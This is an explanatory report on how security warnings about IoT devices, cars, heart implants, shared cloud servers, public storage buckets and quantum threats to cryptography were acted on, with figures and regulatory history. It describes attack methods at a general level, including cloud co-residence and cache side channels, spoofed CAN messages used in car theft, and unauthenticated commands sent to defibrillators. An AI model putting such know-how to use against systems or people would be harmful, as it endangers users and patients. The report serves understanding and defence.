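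*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology shortly before the deadline, found that manufacturers considered the password rule easy to follow. Yet only 17 of the 33 companies that answered had already applied it to all their products. The true rate may have been lower, because some of the 394 manufacturers the researchers identified declined to take part for fear of the consequences of admitting that they did not comply. A separate check of public information about 70 companies found that 32 met the rule at least partly.

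Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that the testing firm SafeShark checked 124 products around the deadline and that 92 (74%) failed. SafeShark failed a product if it broke any of the rules, and many of the failures concerned missing information on manufacturers' websites, so the 74% figure doesn't show how many products still had shared passwords. The figures also describe the first day of the law, when companies had not yet seen how strictly the government would enforce it.

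The European Union (2024) passed a broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software as well as devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products with a secure default configuration and no known exploitable flaws, and must be able to fix flaws through updates. Automatic security updates, where suitable, must be on unless the user turns them off. The list of essential requirements does not mention passwords, but a default password shared by every unit of a product probably would not count as secure. Products already on the market by the deadline are largely exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

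Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This duty also covers products sold before the Act takes full effect.

### Whether exposure has fallen

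A direct test would be to repeat Cui and Stolfo's count with the same types of device and the same login attempts. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, has counted devices that outsiders can reach, but it did not check their passwords. In 2026 it found about 117,000 login pages for one kind of home fibre router. Outsiders should not be able to reach these pages after the router has been set up, but some owners may have chosen strong passwords.

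Other results from Censys suggest that device security in general has improved little. More than 500,000 machines still ran Boa, a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005. Manufacturers often receive Boa in the software that comes with a chip, and may not know that it is in their product. Owners cannot remove it until the manufacturer releases an update, which may never come for an old model.

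Botnets have also survived police action. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, and Kimwolf, a related botnet that infects Android devices. Within four months, the number of reported Aisuru servers was more than double its level before the takedown. Volunteers report these servers, so part of the rise may reflect closer attention. The network equipment company Nokia, which took part in the operation, reported that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 botnets and that the number of devices available for attacks each day had risen from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

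These botnets rely less on factory passwords than Mirai did. Aisuru's operators look for new flaws in device software, and Kimwolf gets in through an Android debugging function that manufacturers or owners have left open. Antonakakis and colleagues predicted in 2017 that attackers would turn to software flaws once passwords improved. A password law alone would therefore leave much of the problem in place, though the change does not prove that passwords have improved, since attackers can use both methods.

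The laws may still be working for new products. There are many more connected devices than in 2016, so a constant number of insecure ones would be a smaller share of the total. Cameras and routers also stay in use for years, and a rule that took effect in 2024 does not change devices installed earlier. Automatic updates can fix some of those older devices. When Mirai's November version spread among Deutsche Telekom's routers, the company repaired them quickly because it could update their software remotely.

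### Taking control of a car

By the 2000s, cars had dozens of small computers controlling the engine, brakes, locks and other parts. They exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus. Every computer receives every message, and a basic CAN message contains nothing that proves who sent it. Bosch introduced this design in the 1980s, when an attacker would have needed to connect a wire to the car. Carmakers later added Bluetooth and mobile phone connections, which made this weakness much more serious.

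In 2010, Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, published tests on a car whose make they did not name. They connected a laptop to the diagnostic port under the dashboard to reach the car's internal network. On a closed runway, they disabled the brakes while the car was moving. They could also stop the engine and lock the brakes on individual wheels.

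Critics answered that someone sitting in the car could cut the brake lines instead. This was a fair objection to the experiment as a threat to drivers in 2010, but it did not apply to an attacker who could reach the car's network from outside. In 2011, Checkoway and others from the same two universities showed that this was already possible. They took over the car through a music file on a CD, through Bluetooth and through a tool that mechanics use. They also called the car's built-in phone and played a recording made to exploit a flaw in the software that answered the call. This let them send messages to the brakes without touching the car.

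The car was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, and its phone was part of OnStar, General Motors' emergency and assistance service. The researchers privately told the company what they had found in 2010. They did not name it in their papers because millions of cars had the same system and any of their drivers could have been a target.

Wired reported in September 2015 that General Motors did not fully protect those cars until late 2014 and early 2015. The company had tried partial measures earlier, including blocks on the mobile phone network. It had to develop a way to send security updates to cars already on the road, and it had no executive in charge of vehicle security until 2014. Stefan Savage, one of the lead researchers, blamed a lack of ability across the industry more than a lack of concern at General Motors.

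No criminal is known to have used the flaw during those years, so keeping the name secret seems not to have harmed drivers. But it did remove one source of pressure, since owners could not complain about a danger they had not heard of. It also let other carmakers tell themselves that the problem was somebody else's.

### The Jeep demonstration

The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek handled their findings more publicly. In 2013 they controlled a Ford and a Toyota from a laptop inside the car, and both companies played down the result because it required physical access. Miller and Valasek then looked for a car they could reach remotely.

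Miller and Valasek chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, whose entertainment system had a mobile connection. The system accepted commands from other devices on the Sprint phone network without a password. They used this to replace the software on a chip that connected the entertainment system to the car's internal network, and could then send messages to the engine, brakes and steering. The brake and steering attacks worked only under certain conditions, such as at low speed or in reverse.

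On 21 July 2015, Wired published Andy Greenberg's account of driving the Jeep on a highway in St. Louis while Miller and Valasek operated it from a house miles away. They turned on the wipers and the radio, then cut the transmission, so the car would not accelerate in fast traffic. Many security researchers criticised the test because other drivers had not agreed to take part.

Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days later. Sprint also blocked the connection the attack used, which protected owners who ignored the recall.

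The article probably caused the recall, but the repair already existed. Fiat Chrysler had been in contact with Miller and Valasek for about nine months and had released an optional update a few days before publication. Owners had to install it from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer, and most would never have heard of it. With the recall, every registered owner was sent a letter. General Motors, by comparison, could repair its cars over the air once it had developed the method, without owners having to do anything.

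### What changed in later cars

Regulators eventually made security a condition of sale. A United Nations regulation requires carmakers to show that they manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life. The European Union applied it to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles in July 2024. About 14 years after the first experiments, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because redesigning the old model to comply would have cost too much. The United States has relied mainly on voluntary guidance.

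Attackers have used the CAN bus to steal cars, though not to crash them. In 2022, thieves in London stole car security researcher Ian Tabor's Toyota RAV4. Tabor and the engineer Ken Tindell traced the theft to a device that criminals sell to each other. A thief pulls away part of the bumper, connects the device to the wires behind the headlight, and sends the car a message that the key is present. The car accepts the message because CAN messages don't identify their sender, a weakness that Koscher and colleagues had described in 2010.

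The researchers had correctly identified the flaw, but the most dramatic danger they demonstrated was a poor guide to how criminals would use it. Criminals can make money by stealing a car but not by disabling a stranger's brakes. A funder who looked only for attacks on moving cars would have concluded that the warning was mistaken.

### The 2008 defibrillator study

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and shocks it if its rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust the device by radio, since the alternative is surgery. In 2008, Halperin and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and a cardiologist, tested whether someone else could also adjust a Medtronic defibrillator that had been on the market since 2003.

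The researchers recorded the signals between the defibrillator and a doctor's programming equipment, worked out the format, and sent signals of their own. The defibrillator transmitted the patient's name and medical details without encryption, and it accepted commands without checking who had sent them. The researchers could turn off its treatments and make it deliver the kind of shock doctors use during testing to provoke a dangerous heart rhythm.

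The experiment used about $30,000 worth of equipment, with the defibrillator on a laboratory bench within about five centimetres of the antenna. Halperin and colleagues considered the immediate risk to patients low and did not advise anyone to have an implant removed. They were concerned that later devices would have longer-range radios and internet connections.

A password would not have been a complete solution, because if a patient collapses in another city, the doctors there need immediate access to the device and may have no way to get the password. Encryption uses power, and replacing an empty battery requires an operation. The researchers therefore built prototypes that drew their energy from the incoming radio signal. One sounded an alarm when someone tried to communicate with the implant, so that the patient could move away. Unlike the makers of cameras, the makers of implants had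 a real design problem that early research could help solve.

Dick Cheney's doctors already took the danger seriously in 2007, when he was US vice president, and disabled the wireless function of his defibrillator. Cheney disclosed this six years later. Few other patients have enemies with the resources to attempt a wireless attack.

### How regulation of medical devices developed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, issued its first detailed guidance on designing security into them in October 2014. The guidance recommended that manufacturers identify security risks during design, restrict access to authorised users and avoid permanent built-in passwords. Further guidance in December 2016 covered devices already in use. Neither document was binding, but a company that ignored them could expect more questions when it applied for approval.

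A dispute over heart devices from St. Jude Medical showed how difficult it is to add protection later. In August 2016, the security firm MedSec and Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in St. Jude's share price, published claims that the devices had flaws. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. The financial motive was good reason for suspicion, but in January 2017 the FDA confirmed that an attacker could use the company's home monitoring equipment to send commands to an implant.

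In August 2017, Abbott, which had since bought St. Jude, released an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic, where staff installed it in about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, the company estimated that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely. If every patient had accepted the update, that rate would have meant about 14 failures, each in a clinic with staff ready to respond. The FDA knew of no attack on these pacemakers, so doctors had to weigh the small estimated risk of device failure against a risk of attack that nobody could measure.

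Medtronic had not fully fixed its products either. In March 2019, US authorities warned that the radio system in many of its newer defibrillators had no encryption and did not check who was sending commands. Halperin and colleagues had reported the same flaw in an older Medtronic model 11 years earlier. It now affected as many as 750,000 devices, and the newer radio worked over a longer range.

Congress made security a legal requirement in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main US law on food, drugs and medical devices. A manufacturer that applies to sell a new device that contains software and could connect to the internet must now have a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, be able to supply updates, and list the device's software components. That list would help the manufacturer discover an abandoned program like Boa. The requirements cover applications made from 29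 March 2023, and the FDA can refuse one that lacks the information. The law does not require companies to replace older devices.

The FDA issued guidance explaining the law in June 2025. The agency interprets the requirement broadly, so a device with a USB port may be covered even if the manufacturer never intended it to be connected to the internet. In February 2026 the agency reissued the guidance to match new quality-control rules for manufacturers, without major changes to the security advice.

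### Why there is no record of harm to patients

The FDA said in its notices about the St. Jude and Medtronic devices that it knew of no patient harmed by an attack on the devices. No confirmed case of such harm involving any other implant has become public since the 2008 study.

One explanation is that prevention worked. Researchers reported flaws before criminals found them, manufacturers closed some of the easiest routes, and the FDA's questions probably kept many weak designs off the market. Nobody can count the attacks that would have happened otherwise.

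However, prevention cannot explain the whole record. Hundreds of thousands of people carried defibrillators that accepted unauthenticated commands for more than a decade after the flaw became public, and there is no sign that anyone exploited it. If many people had wanted to exploit it, some would probably have tried.

Alternatively, researchers may have overrated the threat to heart implants because they concentrated on what an attacker could do and gave less thought to why anyone would do it. An attacker usually had to be near the patient, could harm only one person at a time, and had easier ways to commit murder. Mirai's creators could attack from anywhere and charge for it. Criminals seeking money from medicine attacked hospitals' computer systems instead. In June 2024 a ransomware group disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and King's College Hospital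 later said that the resulting delay in blood testing had contributed to a patient's death.

The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many implants keep limited records of the commands they receive, and a doctor would not normally suspect an attack when a patient with serious heart disease dies. A few murders could have gone unnoticed, though someone would almost certainly have noticed a large campaign.

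The second explanation fits the first decade better, since the protections were incomplete. It is less reassuring about newer implants that communicate with a home monitor or phone, because an attacker who broke into the manufacturer's servers might reach thousands of patients at once and demand a ransom. The FDA can justify requiring new implants to check who is sending commands even if such an attack is very unlikely, since the check adds little to the cost of a new design. Replacing existing implants would require much stronger evidence of danger, because the surgery can cause infections and occasionally kills patients.

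## Cloud computing: shared servers and public storage

Cloud companies rent out computers and storage over the internet, and they often run several customers' programs on the same machine. In 2009, researchers showed that an attacker could get onto the same machine as a chosen Amazon customer and observe some of its activity. Amazon began blocking their method before they presented the work at a conference. Other researchers have since found new methods, but, as with heart implants, no criminal is known to have used one. In 2013, a security company warned that many customers had opened their stored files to the public, a much simpler problem. Criminals did exploit this mistake, and Amazon took ten years to turn on a protective setting for every new storage area.

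### Why neighbours on one server can leak information

Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) rents out virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical server and keeps their memory apart. Sharing servers makes the service cheap because few customers keep a whole server busy all the time. In 2009 the smallest virtual machine cost 10 cents an hour, and eight of them seemed to fit on one server.

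The hypervisor does not stop virtual machines on the same server from sharing the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can fill the cache with their own data, wait while a neighbour's program runs, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. If the neighbour's program has displaced some of the attacker's data, the processor has to fetch it from slower memory. The delay shows how busy the neighbour was, and finer measurements can show which parts of the cache it used. Researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

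By 2009, researchers had already used cache timing to recover encryption keys from other programs on an ordinary computer. The attacker first had to get a program onto the victim's computer, which limited the danger. The cloud made the same weakness more severe, because anyone with a credit card could rent space on a server that strangers were using.

### Finding a target in Amazon's cloud

An attacker still had to find the right server among many thousands. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) began by mapping EC2. Every virtual machine had a public internet address and an internal one, and Amazon's directory translated public addresses into internal ones for anyone inside the cloud. The researchers rented 300 virtual machines, 20 of each of five sizes in each of three zones, and found that the internal addresses were grouped by zone and size. An attacker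 could therefore look up a website's internal address and learn which size of machine to rent and in which zone.

The next step was to check whether two virtual machines shared a server. All of a server's traffic passed through a management program, whose address appeared in a traced route to any of its machines. Two machines with the same management address were therefore on the same server. The researchers confirmed this on 31 pairs of their own machines by sending short messages through the shared hard disk. One machine kept the disk busy to send a 1 and left it alone to send a 0, while the other timed its own disk reads. Of 62 messages, 60 arrived intact and the other two had a single wrong bit.

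EC2 also tended to place newly started machines on the same small group of servers. The researchers started a victim machine and, within about five minutes, 20 more from another account. In 12 of 30 attempts (40%), one of the 20 ended up on the same server as the victim. Twenty small machines cost $2 an hour. The success rate was about the same when the attacker waited two days. An attacker could also send a website so many requests that it automatically started new machines, and then try to get onto the same servers as those machines.

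Without this timing, the attack was much less efficient. Over 18 days, 1,785 of the researchers' machines landed beside 141 (8.4%) of the 1,686 web servers that other customers were already running.

### What the 2009 researchers extracted

On EC2 itself, Ristenpart and colleagues measured how heavily a neighbour was using the cache. They could tell when its web server was receiving requests, and the readings rose as they increased its traffic from 50 to 200 requests a minute. A company might use this to estimate how many visitors a competitor's site gets.

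They also detected keystrokes on a neighbouring virtual machine, timing them to within about 13 milliseconds and missing 5% of them. Earlier research had shown that such timings can help an attacker work out a password. But they did this on an otherwise idle laboratory server that resembled Amazon's. On EC2, the hypervisor moved virtual machines between processor cores, so the attacker and victim would have shared a core only about a quarter of the time.

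The researchers measured only their own machines and did not recover a password or an encryption key. Eran Tromer said in MIT Technology Review's *Vulnerability Seen in Amazon's Cloud-Computing* (2009) that they had not yet demonstrated key theft in the cloud, but the side channels could be used for it.

Ristenpart and colleagues thought the only foolproof remedy was to let customers pay for servers they share with nobody else. They calculated that, with good planning, this should waste at most one server's worth of capacity per customer for each type of machine. That would add little to the costs of a company with hundreds of servers.

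### Amazon's reply and what it changed

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), replied on 17 September 2009. According to its *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (2009), AWS was already adding safeguards against the mapping techniques. By 23 October, a spokeswoman said the safeguards were in place but would not describe them.

AWS was less concerned about the side channels. It called them hypothetical and said the researchers had tested them in a laboratory setup that did not match EC2. This was a fair description of the keystroke experiment, but the researchers had measured cache use and web traffic on EC2 itself.

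In March 2011 Amazon began offering virtual machines on servers reserved for one customer, as the researchers had recommended. The paper may have had little influence on the decision, because Amazon presented the option mainly as a way to satisfy company policies and regulations that require separate hardware.

Two groups tested Amazon's cloud again for papers published in 2015. In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that private networks had made the old map ineffective. These networks hide a customer's internal addresses from other customers. They also send traffic between customers through the wider data centre network, so neighbouring machines no longer reply noticeably faster than distant ones.

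Varadarajan and colleagues then found another test, which uses instructions that briefly lock the connection between the processor and main memory, slowing every other virtual machine on the server. When the researchers ran these instructions on the same physical machine as one of their own web servers, the web server's average response time rose from 4.7 to 10.6 milliseconds, a difference that anyone requesting pages over the internet could measure.

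They used tests of this kind to measure how often attackers land beside victims on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For comparison, they calculated the chance of at least one match if a provider placed machines at random:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − v/N)^a

Here v is the number of victims, each on its own server, a is the number of attacking machines and N is the number of servers. With 20 victims, 20 attackers and 1,000 servers, the chance that at least one attacker shares a server with a victim is 33%. On EC2, this happened in 88% of a small number of trials when the attackers started five minutes after the victims. The assumption of 1,000 servers favoured Amazon, whose smallest data centres reportedly had about 50,000. At that size, random placement would produce a match less than 1% of the time. An attempt cost between 14 cents and about $8, depending on the cloud and the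 number of machines.

These figures count a match with any of 20 victims. In *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, Xu, Wang and Wu usually had to start 300 to 400 virtual machines to share a server with one particular target on EC2. At the 2009 success rate, two or three rounds of 20 machines would usually have been enough. For targets in private networks, they estimated each target's size and zone from response times, and succeeded with 18 of 40. Some of those successes took more than 1,000 machines and many hours. Private networks then contained only about 17% of the active machines in Amazon's largest region.

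By 2020, none of the 2009 network tests still identified neighbours on Amazon's cloud. One still worked on OpenStack, free software that organisations use to run their own clouds. In a trial across eight servers, that test was right 86% of the time.

Amazon confirmed that the 2009 paper led to the first safeguards, but the paper's role in the spread of private networks is less certain. Varadarajan and colleagues state that providers adopted stronger isolation "in part due to" the paper, but Ristenpart co-wrote both papers. Amazon had also announced its private network service in August 2009, before it replied to the paper, and sold it as a way to extend a company's own network into the cloud. Xu and colleagues believe that Amazon changed how it places machines to make the attack harder, but they inferred this from outside the company. They also note that EC2 had grown, which would make any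 one target harder to reach even if Amazon had not known about the attack.

### From measuring traffic to stealing keys

Researchers eventually did what Tromer had said was possible. In a 2012 laboratory experiment, a group that included Ristenpart recovered a decryption key from a neighbouring virtual machine. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) describes a similar attack on Google Cloud Run, a service on which customers run programs without managing a server. The target was a program that creates digital signatures, using a secret number for each. The attack typically recovered 81% of the bits of that number, in 19 seconds on average. Someone who collects enough of these bits can often calculate the signing key. The researchers attacked only their own program, which used signature software with a known weakness.

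Placement has remained possible on such services too. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) got programs from different accounts onto the same machine in Microsoft's Azure Functions, although they did not try to take data. They also found that reserved servers, the remedy Ristenpart and colleagues had recommended, cost at least $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, more than ten times as much as running the same small workload on a shared service. Large customers can afford this, but most small ones will keep sharing.

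The most serious demonstration combined two weaknesses that cloud companies thought they had under control. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched can stay in the cache. In August 2018, researchers and Intel disclosed L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in many Intel processors that let a virtual machine read any data in the nearest cache, including other customers' data.

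According to AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018), Amazon had updated every EC2 server by 16 August, two days after the disclosure. Customers did not have to do anything to the servers, though AWS also supplied updates for the operating systems inside their virtual machines. The researchers had discovered the flaw in January, so Amazon probably had months to prepare.

The complete software fix for older processors would have made them much slower. Cloud companies chose measures that slowed processors less, such as emptying the cache before a virtual machine resumed and keeping different customers off the same processor core. The hypervisor could still briefly use one half of a core while a customer used the other half. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice.

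In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues describe L1TF Reloaded, an attack that lets one virtual machine read the memory of another on the same server. One half of their virtual machine repeatedly sent the hypervisor a request that made the processor guess wrongly and load a chosen piece of memory into the cache. The other half used the L1TF processor flaw to read that memory before the hypervisor emptied the cache. The attack read only about one byte a second, with many errors, so they could not copy the whole memory. They started from the hypervisor's records of their own machine and followed the addresses stored there to a neighbouring virtual machine, then to its web server, and finally to the private key that proves the website's identity. Every few steps, they checked that they had reached the right kind of record.

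On Google's cloud this took 15 hours on average. On Amazon's, the same attack revealed some of the hypervisor's own data but no customer data, because Amazon had already removed customers' memory from the area the hypervisor can normally reach. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi of AWS told customers that their data on the company's current system was not at risk. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given, and introduced a broader protection in response. Google's earlier measures had been in use for years, so the company probably would not have replaced them then without the demonstration.

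### Whether anyone has used these attacks

No one has publicly reported a criminal using a side channel to steal data from another customer on the same cloud server. The same is true of some other attacks on shared servers. In 2026 researchers found a memory error in software that keeps virtual machines apart, but according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), Google had seen no evidence that anyone was using it against customers.

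As with heart implants, some attacks could have gone unnoticed. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, ran versions of their attack on Google's and Amazon's clouds for weeks, and neither company's monitoring detected them. Both companies had given permission, and the researchers used servers with no other customers, but they were looking for what a criminal would want. A victim whose key had leaked this way would find no broken password or strange login.

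Even so, criminals probably use these attacks rarely, if at all, because they have easier options. Hertogh and colleagues needed expert knowledge and 15 hours on the same server as their target to get one key. In the 2010s, a criminal could often get a company's files by guessing a web address.

### Rapid7's count of public buckets

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) keeps files in containers called buckets. Each bucket has a unique name that forms part of its web address. Customers can make a bucket public, and many have good reason to, because websites often use buckets to deliver pictures and downloads.

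In March 2013, Will Vandevanter of the security company Rapid7 published a count of public buckets. Rapid7 guessed bucket names by adding endings such as "-backup" to the names of large companies and popular websites, and collected others from links and search results. A public bucket returned a list of its contents, and a private one returned an error message. Of the 12,328 buckets Rapid7 found, 1,951 were public, or about one in six.

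The public buckets listed around 126 billion files. Not every listed file could be opened, because each had its own permissions. Rapid7 sampled more than 40,000 files that anyone could open. Some were harmless, but others included a car dealer's sales records, employees' personal information and copies of databases. The one-in-six figure is not a reliable rate for all of S3, because buckets with guessable names may differ from the rest, and the count included buckets that were public on purpose.

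Amazon replied that buckets were private by default and that customers had opened these themselves. This was true, and the private default made S3 safer from the start than a camera with a factory password. The reply also followed what Amazon calls the shared responsibility model, in which the provider protects the buildings, servers and hypervisor, while the customer protects its own data and decides who may use it. Under this model, Amazon had to stop strangers from mapping EC2, but a customer who published a database by mistake was responsible for the exposure.

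The party responsible under this division was not necessarily the one who could most easily prevent the mistake. Amazon designed the permission settings, which were confusing. Customers could grant access in two overlapping ways, for individual files as well as whole buckets. One option was to allow "authenticated users", which meant anyone with an Amazon cloud account, though many people could reasonably take it to mean their own staff. These accounts were free to open. In 2017 Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, exposed details of at least 2.2 million customers through this setting.

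### The leaks of 2017 and Amazon's changes

Researchers found many other open buckets that year. In June the security company UpGuard reported that Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the Republican Party, had exposed information on about 198 million US voters. In July it reported that a supplier to the phone company Verizon had exposed up to 14 million customer records, though Verizon put the number at 6 million. The consulting firm Accenture left open four buckets containing passwords and keys for its own cloud service.

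In these cases, researchers found the data and told the owners, and it is often unclear whether anyone else had copied it. But criminals were also looking for buckets, especially ones that let strangers change files. In February 2018 a researcher found that someone had used an open bucket to add a program to a Los Angeles Times web page. The program used visitors' computers to generate cryptocurrency. In 2019 the security company RiskIQ reported that a group had searched for writable buckets and inserted code for stealing card numbers into files used by more than 17,000 websites. The first of these attacks came about five years after Rapid7's count, though earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

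Amazon introduced protections in stages. In July 2017 it emailed customers who had public buckets, and in November it added a prominent "Public" label to its web console. A year later it released Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any permission that would make a bucket public. A company could apply it to its whole account so that one employee's mistake could not expose a database. Amazon first made the setting the default for buckets created in the web console, and in April 2023 it began turning it on for all new buckets, including those that customers' programs create.

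Amazon announced the last change four months in advance because programs that created public buckets would stop working unless their owners adjusted them. This was a mild form of lock-in, which also explains why Amazon left existing buckets alone. Closing them could have broken millions of web pages, so a bucket that someone opened by mistake in 2015 may still be open.

It is hard to show that Rapid7's warning caused any of these changes. Rapid7 reported in 2013 that Amazon had alerted customers and was working on ways to find misconfigured buckets, but the major changes came more than four years later. The leaks of 2017 are a more likely cause, because Amazon sent its emails within weeks of the news about Deep Root and Verizon. When Amazon released Block Public Access, it said it wanted to prevent a simple mistake or misunderstanding from allowing public access, and it did not mention any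 particular leak. It said the 2023 change made its existing recommendations automatic.

Block Public Access also does not help when an attacker gets in through a program that is allowed to read private buckets. In 2019 an attacker obtained temporary credentials by exploiting a firewall that the bank Capital One ran on Amazon's cloud. The firewall had permission to read far more than it needed, and the attacker copied data on about 106 million people. Excessive permissions are also a problem with AI agents. In November 2019 Amazon released a safer way of supplying credentials but left the old one available.

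### Why some fixes took days and others took years

Amazon's record seems to show that a provider repairs its own systems much faster than it protects customers from predictable mistakes:

| Problem | Who was responsible | Public warning | Amazon's change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping of EC2 | Amazon | By September 2009 | Safeguards in place by October 2009 | Weeks |
| L1TF in Intel processors | Amazon, for its servers | August 2018 | All servers updated by 16 August 2018 | Two days |
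| Public buckets | Customers | March 2013 | Public access blocked on all new buckets from April 2023 | Ten years |

The comparison is less clear than it looks in the table, because the fast changes were only partial fixes. Amazon hid its map within weeks, but attackers could still get onto the same server as a target in 2015. Google's measures against L1TF left an opening for about seven years. If the table showed when each problem was fully solved, the side channels would have no date, because customers still share processors. Amazon also warned about buckets long before it changed the default.

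Cost and disruption probably explain the delays better than formal responsibility does. Hiding internal addresses and emptying a cache cost relatively little, and most customers never noticed. Ending server sharing would have removed the main reason the cloud was cheap, and blocking public buckets would have broken some customers' programs. But responsibility still mattered, because Amazon had less reason to build Block Public Access while it could point out that customers had opened the buckets themselves. The feature needed no new science, and Amazon could have built it soon after Rapid7's count, when there were far fewer buckets and programs to disrupt.

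The two problems also called for different kinds of spending. Cloud companies needed research to learn that their defences against L1TF could fail, and Amazon's deeper protection shows that preparing for attacks before they appear can work. Another count of public buckets would have added little after 2013. Money would have been better spent on making permission settings clearer and persuading Amazon to block public access by default.

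## Post-quantum cryptography: preparing for a machine not yet built

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described how a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. No one is publicly known to have built one large enough, but governments and companies have prepared anyway. The US government published its first replacement standards in 2024, and major browsers already use one of them. Public review also eliminated several weak designs before many people depended on them. In 2026, however, AI models found a serious flaw in a candidate standard and a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind the two main standards.

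### What Shor's algorithm would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two must agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easier than finding the two primes from 3,233. If the primes have hundreds of digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer find them in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common system, relies on a related problem called the discrete logarithm.

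*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* showed that a quantum computer could solve both of these problems in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the number. Doubling the key length might make the attack only about eight times slower, so longer keys would not prevent it for long.

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. When the powers of 2 are divided by 15, for example, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, and then 2, 4, 8, 1 again, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For an RSA key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats. A quantum computer can hold many powers in one combined state, and Shor's algorithm makes them interfere so that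 measurements reveal the length of the pattern.

Once both sides have a key, they encrypt their messages with a different kind of cipher, such as AES. Quantum computers would weaken these ciphers much less. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will continue to approve those with at least 128 bits of security, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026).

### Why data recorded today is at risk

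Someone who records a connection today gets a copy of both the key exchange and the encrypted messages. A future quantum computer could recover the key from the exchange and decrypt everything. Switching to post-quantum cryptography before then protects new messages but not the ones already copied.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on 22 June, describes collecting encrypted data for later decryption as a risk. The National Security Agency (NSA) states that adversaries are already doing it. Neither the White House nor the NSA has published evidence, and a company would see no sign that someone had copied its traffic.

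Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less urgent in most cases. An attacker can forge one only after the machine exists, and by then most websites could have switched. The exceptions are products such as satellites and industrial controllers, which may stay in use for decades with a signature check that nobody can update.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems needing long-term secrecy should move well before the machine arrives. His rule for when to start, now known as Mosca's inequality, is that there is a problem if:

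x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes, and z is the time until a capable machine exists. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects the machine in 15 years. Then x + y is 18 years, which is three years longer than z.

A record sent in year 5 must stay secret until year 15, when the machine arrives, so it is just safe. Records sent between year 5 and the end of the migration in year 8 will still be sensitive then, so three years of data are exposed. The hospital could avoid this by finishing the migration in five years instead of eight.

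The result depends heavily on x, the number of years the data must stay secret. An organization whose data loses its value after a year has x + y = 1 + 8 = 9 and could wait another six years before starting. If the data must stay secret for 25 years, even an immediate switch comes too late for some of the traffic that attackers have already recorded. The same comparison can be used for other slow replacements, including defences for AI systems, but it requires an estimate of z, the time until the threat arrives, which is usually the least certain of the three.

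### The search for replacements

NIST issued its call for new designs in December 2016, 22 years after Shor's first paper. Robert McEliece had already published a system based on error-correcting codes in 1978, before anyone had a quantum threat in mind, and others had developed lattice-based systems from the 1990s. This academic work cost little compared with replacing the world's encryption, and it gave NIST several families of designs to choose from.

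Teams submitted 82 designs. NIST accepted 69 as complete, published them, and invited anyone to attack them. After three rounds, it chose four designs in July 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two sides agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either scheme involves finding short distances in such a grid, and there is no known practical way to do this on an ordinary or quantum computer at the sizes the standards use.

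### Why this work attracted money early

Shor had specified which mathematical problems a quantum computer would solve, so a government could list the systems at risk. It did not have to guess how criminals would behave, which had been the difficulty with heart implants. Nobody had to demonstrate the attack on a live system to show that RSA would fail.

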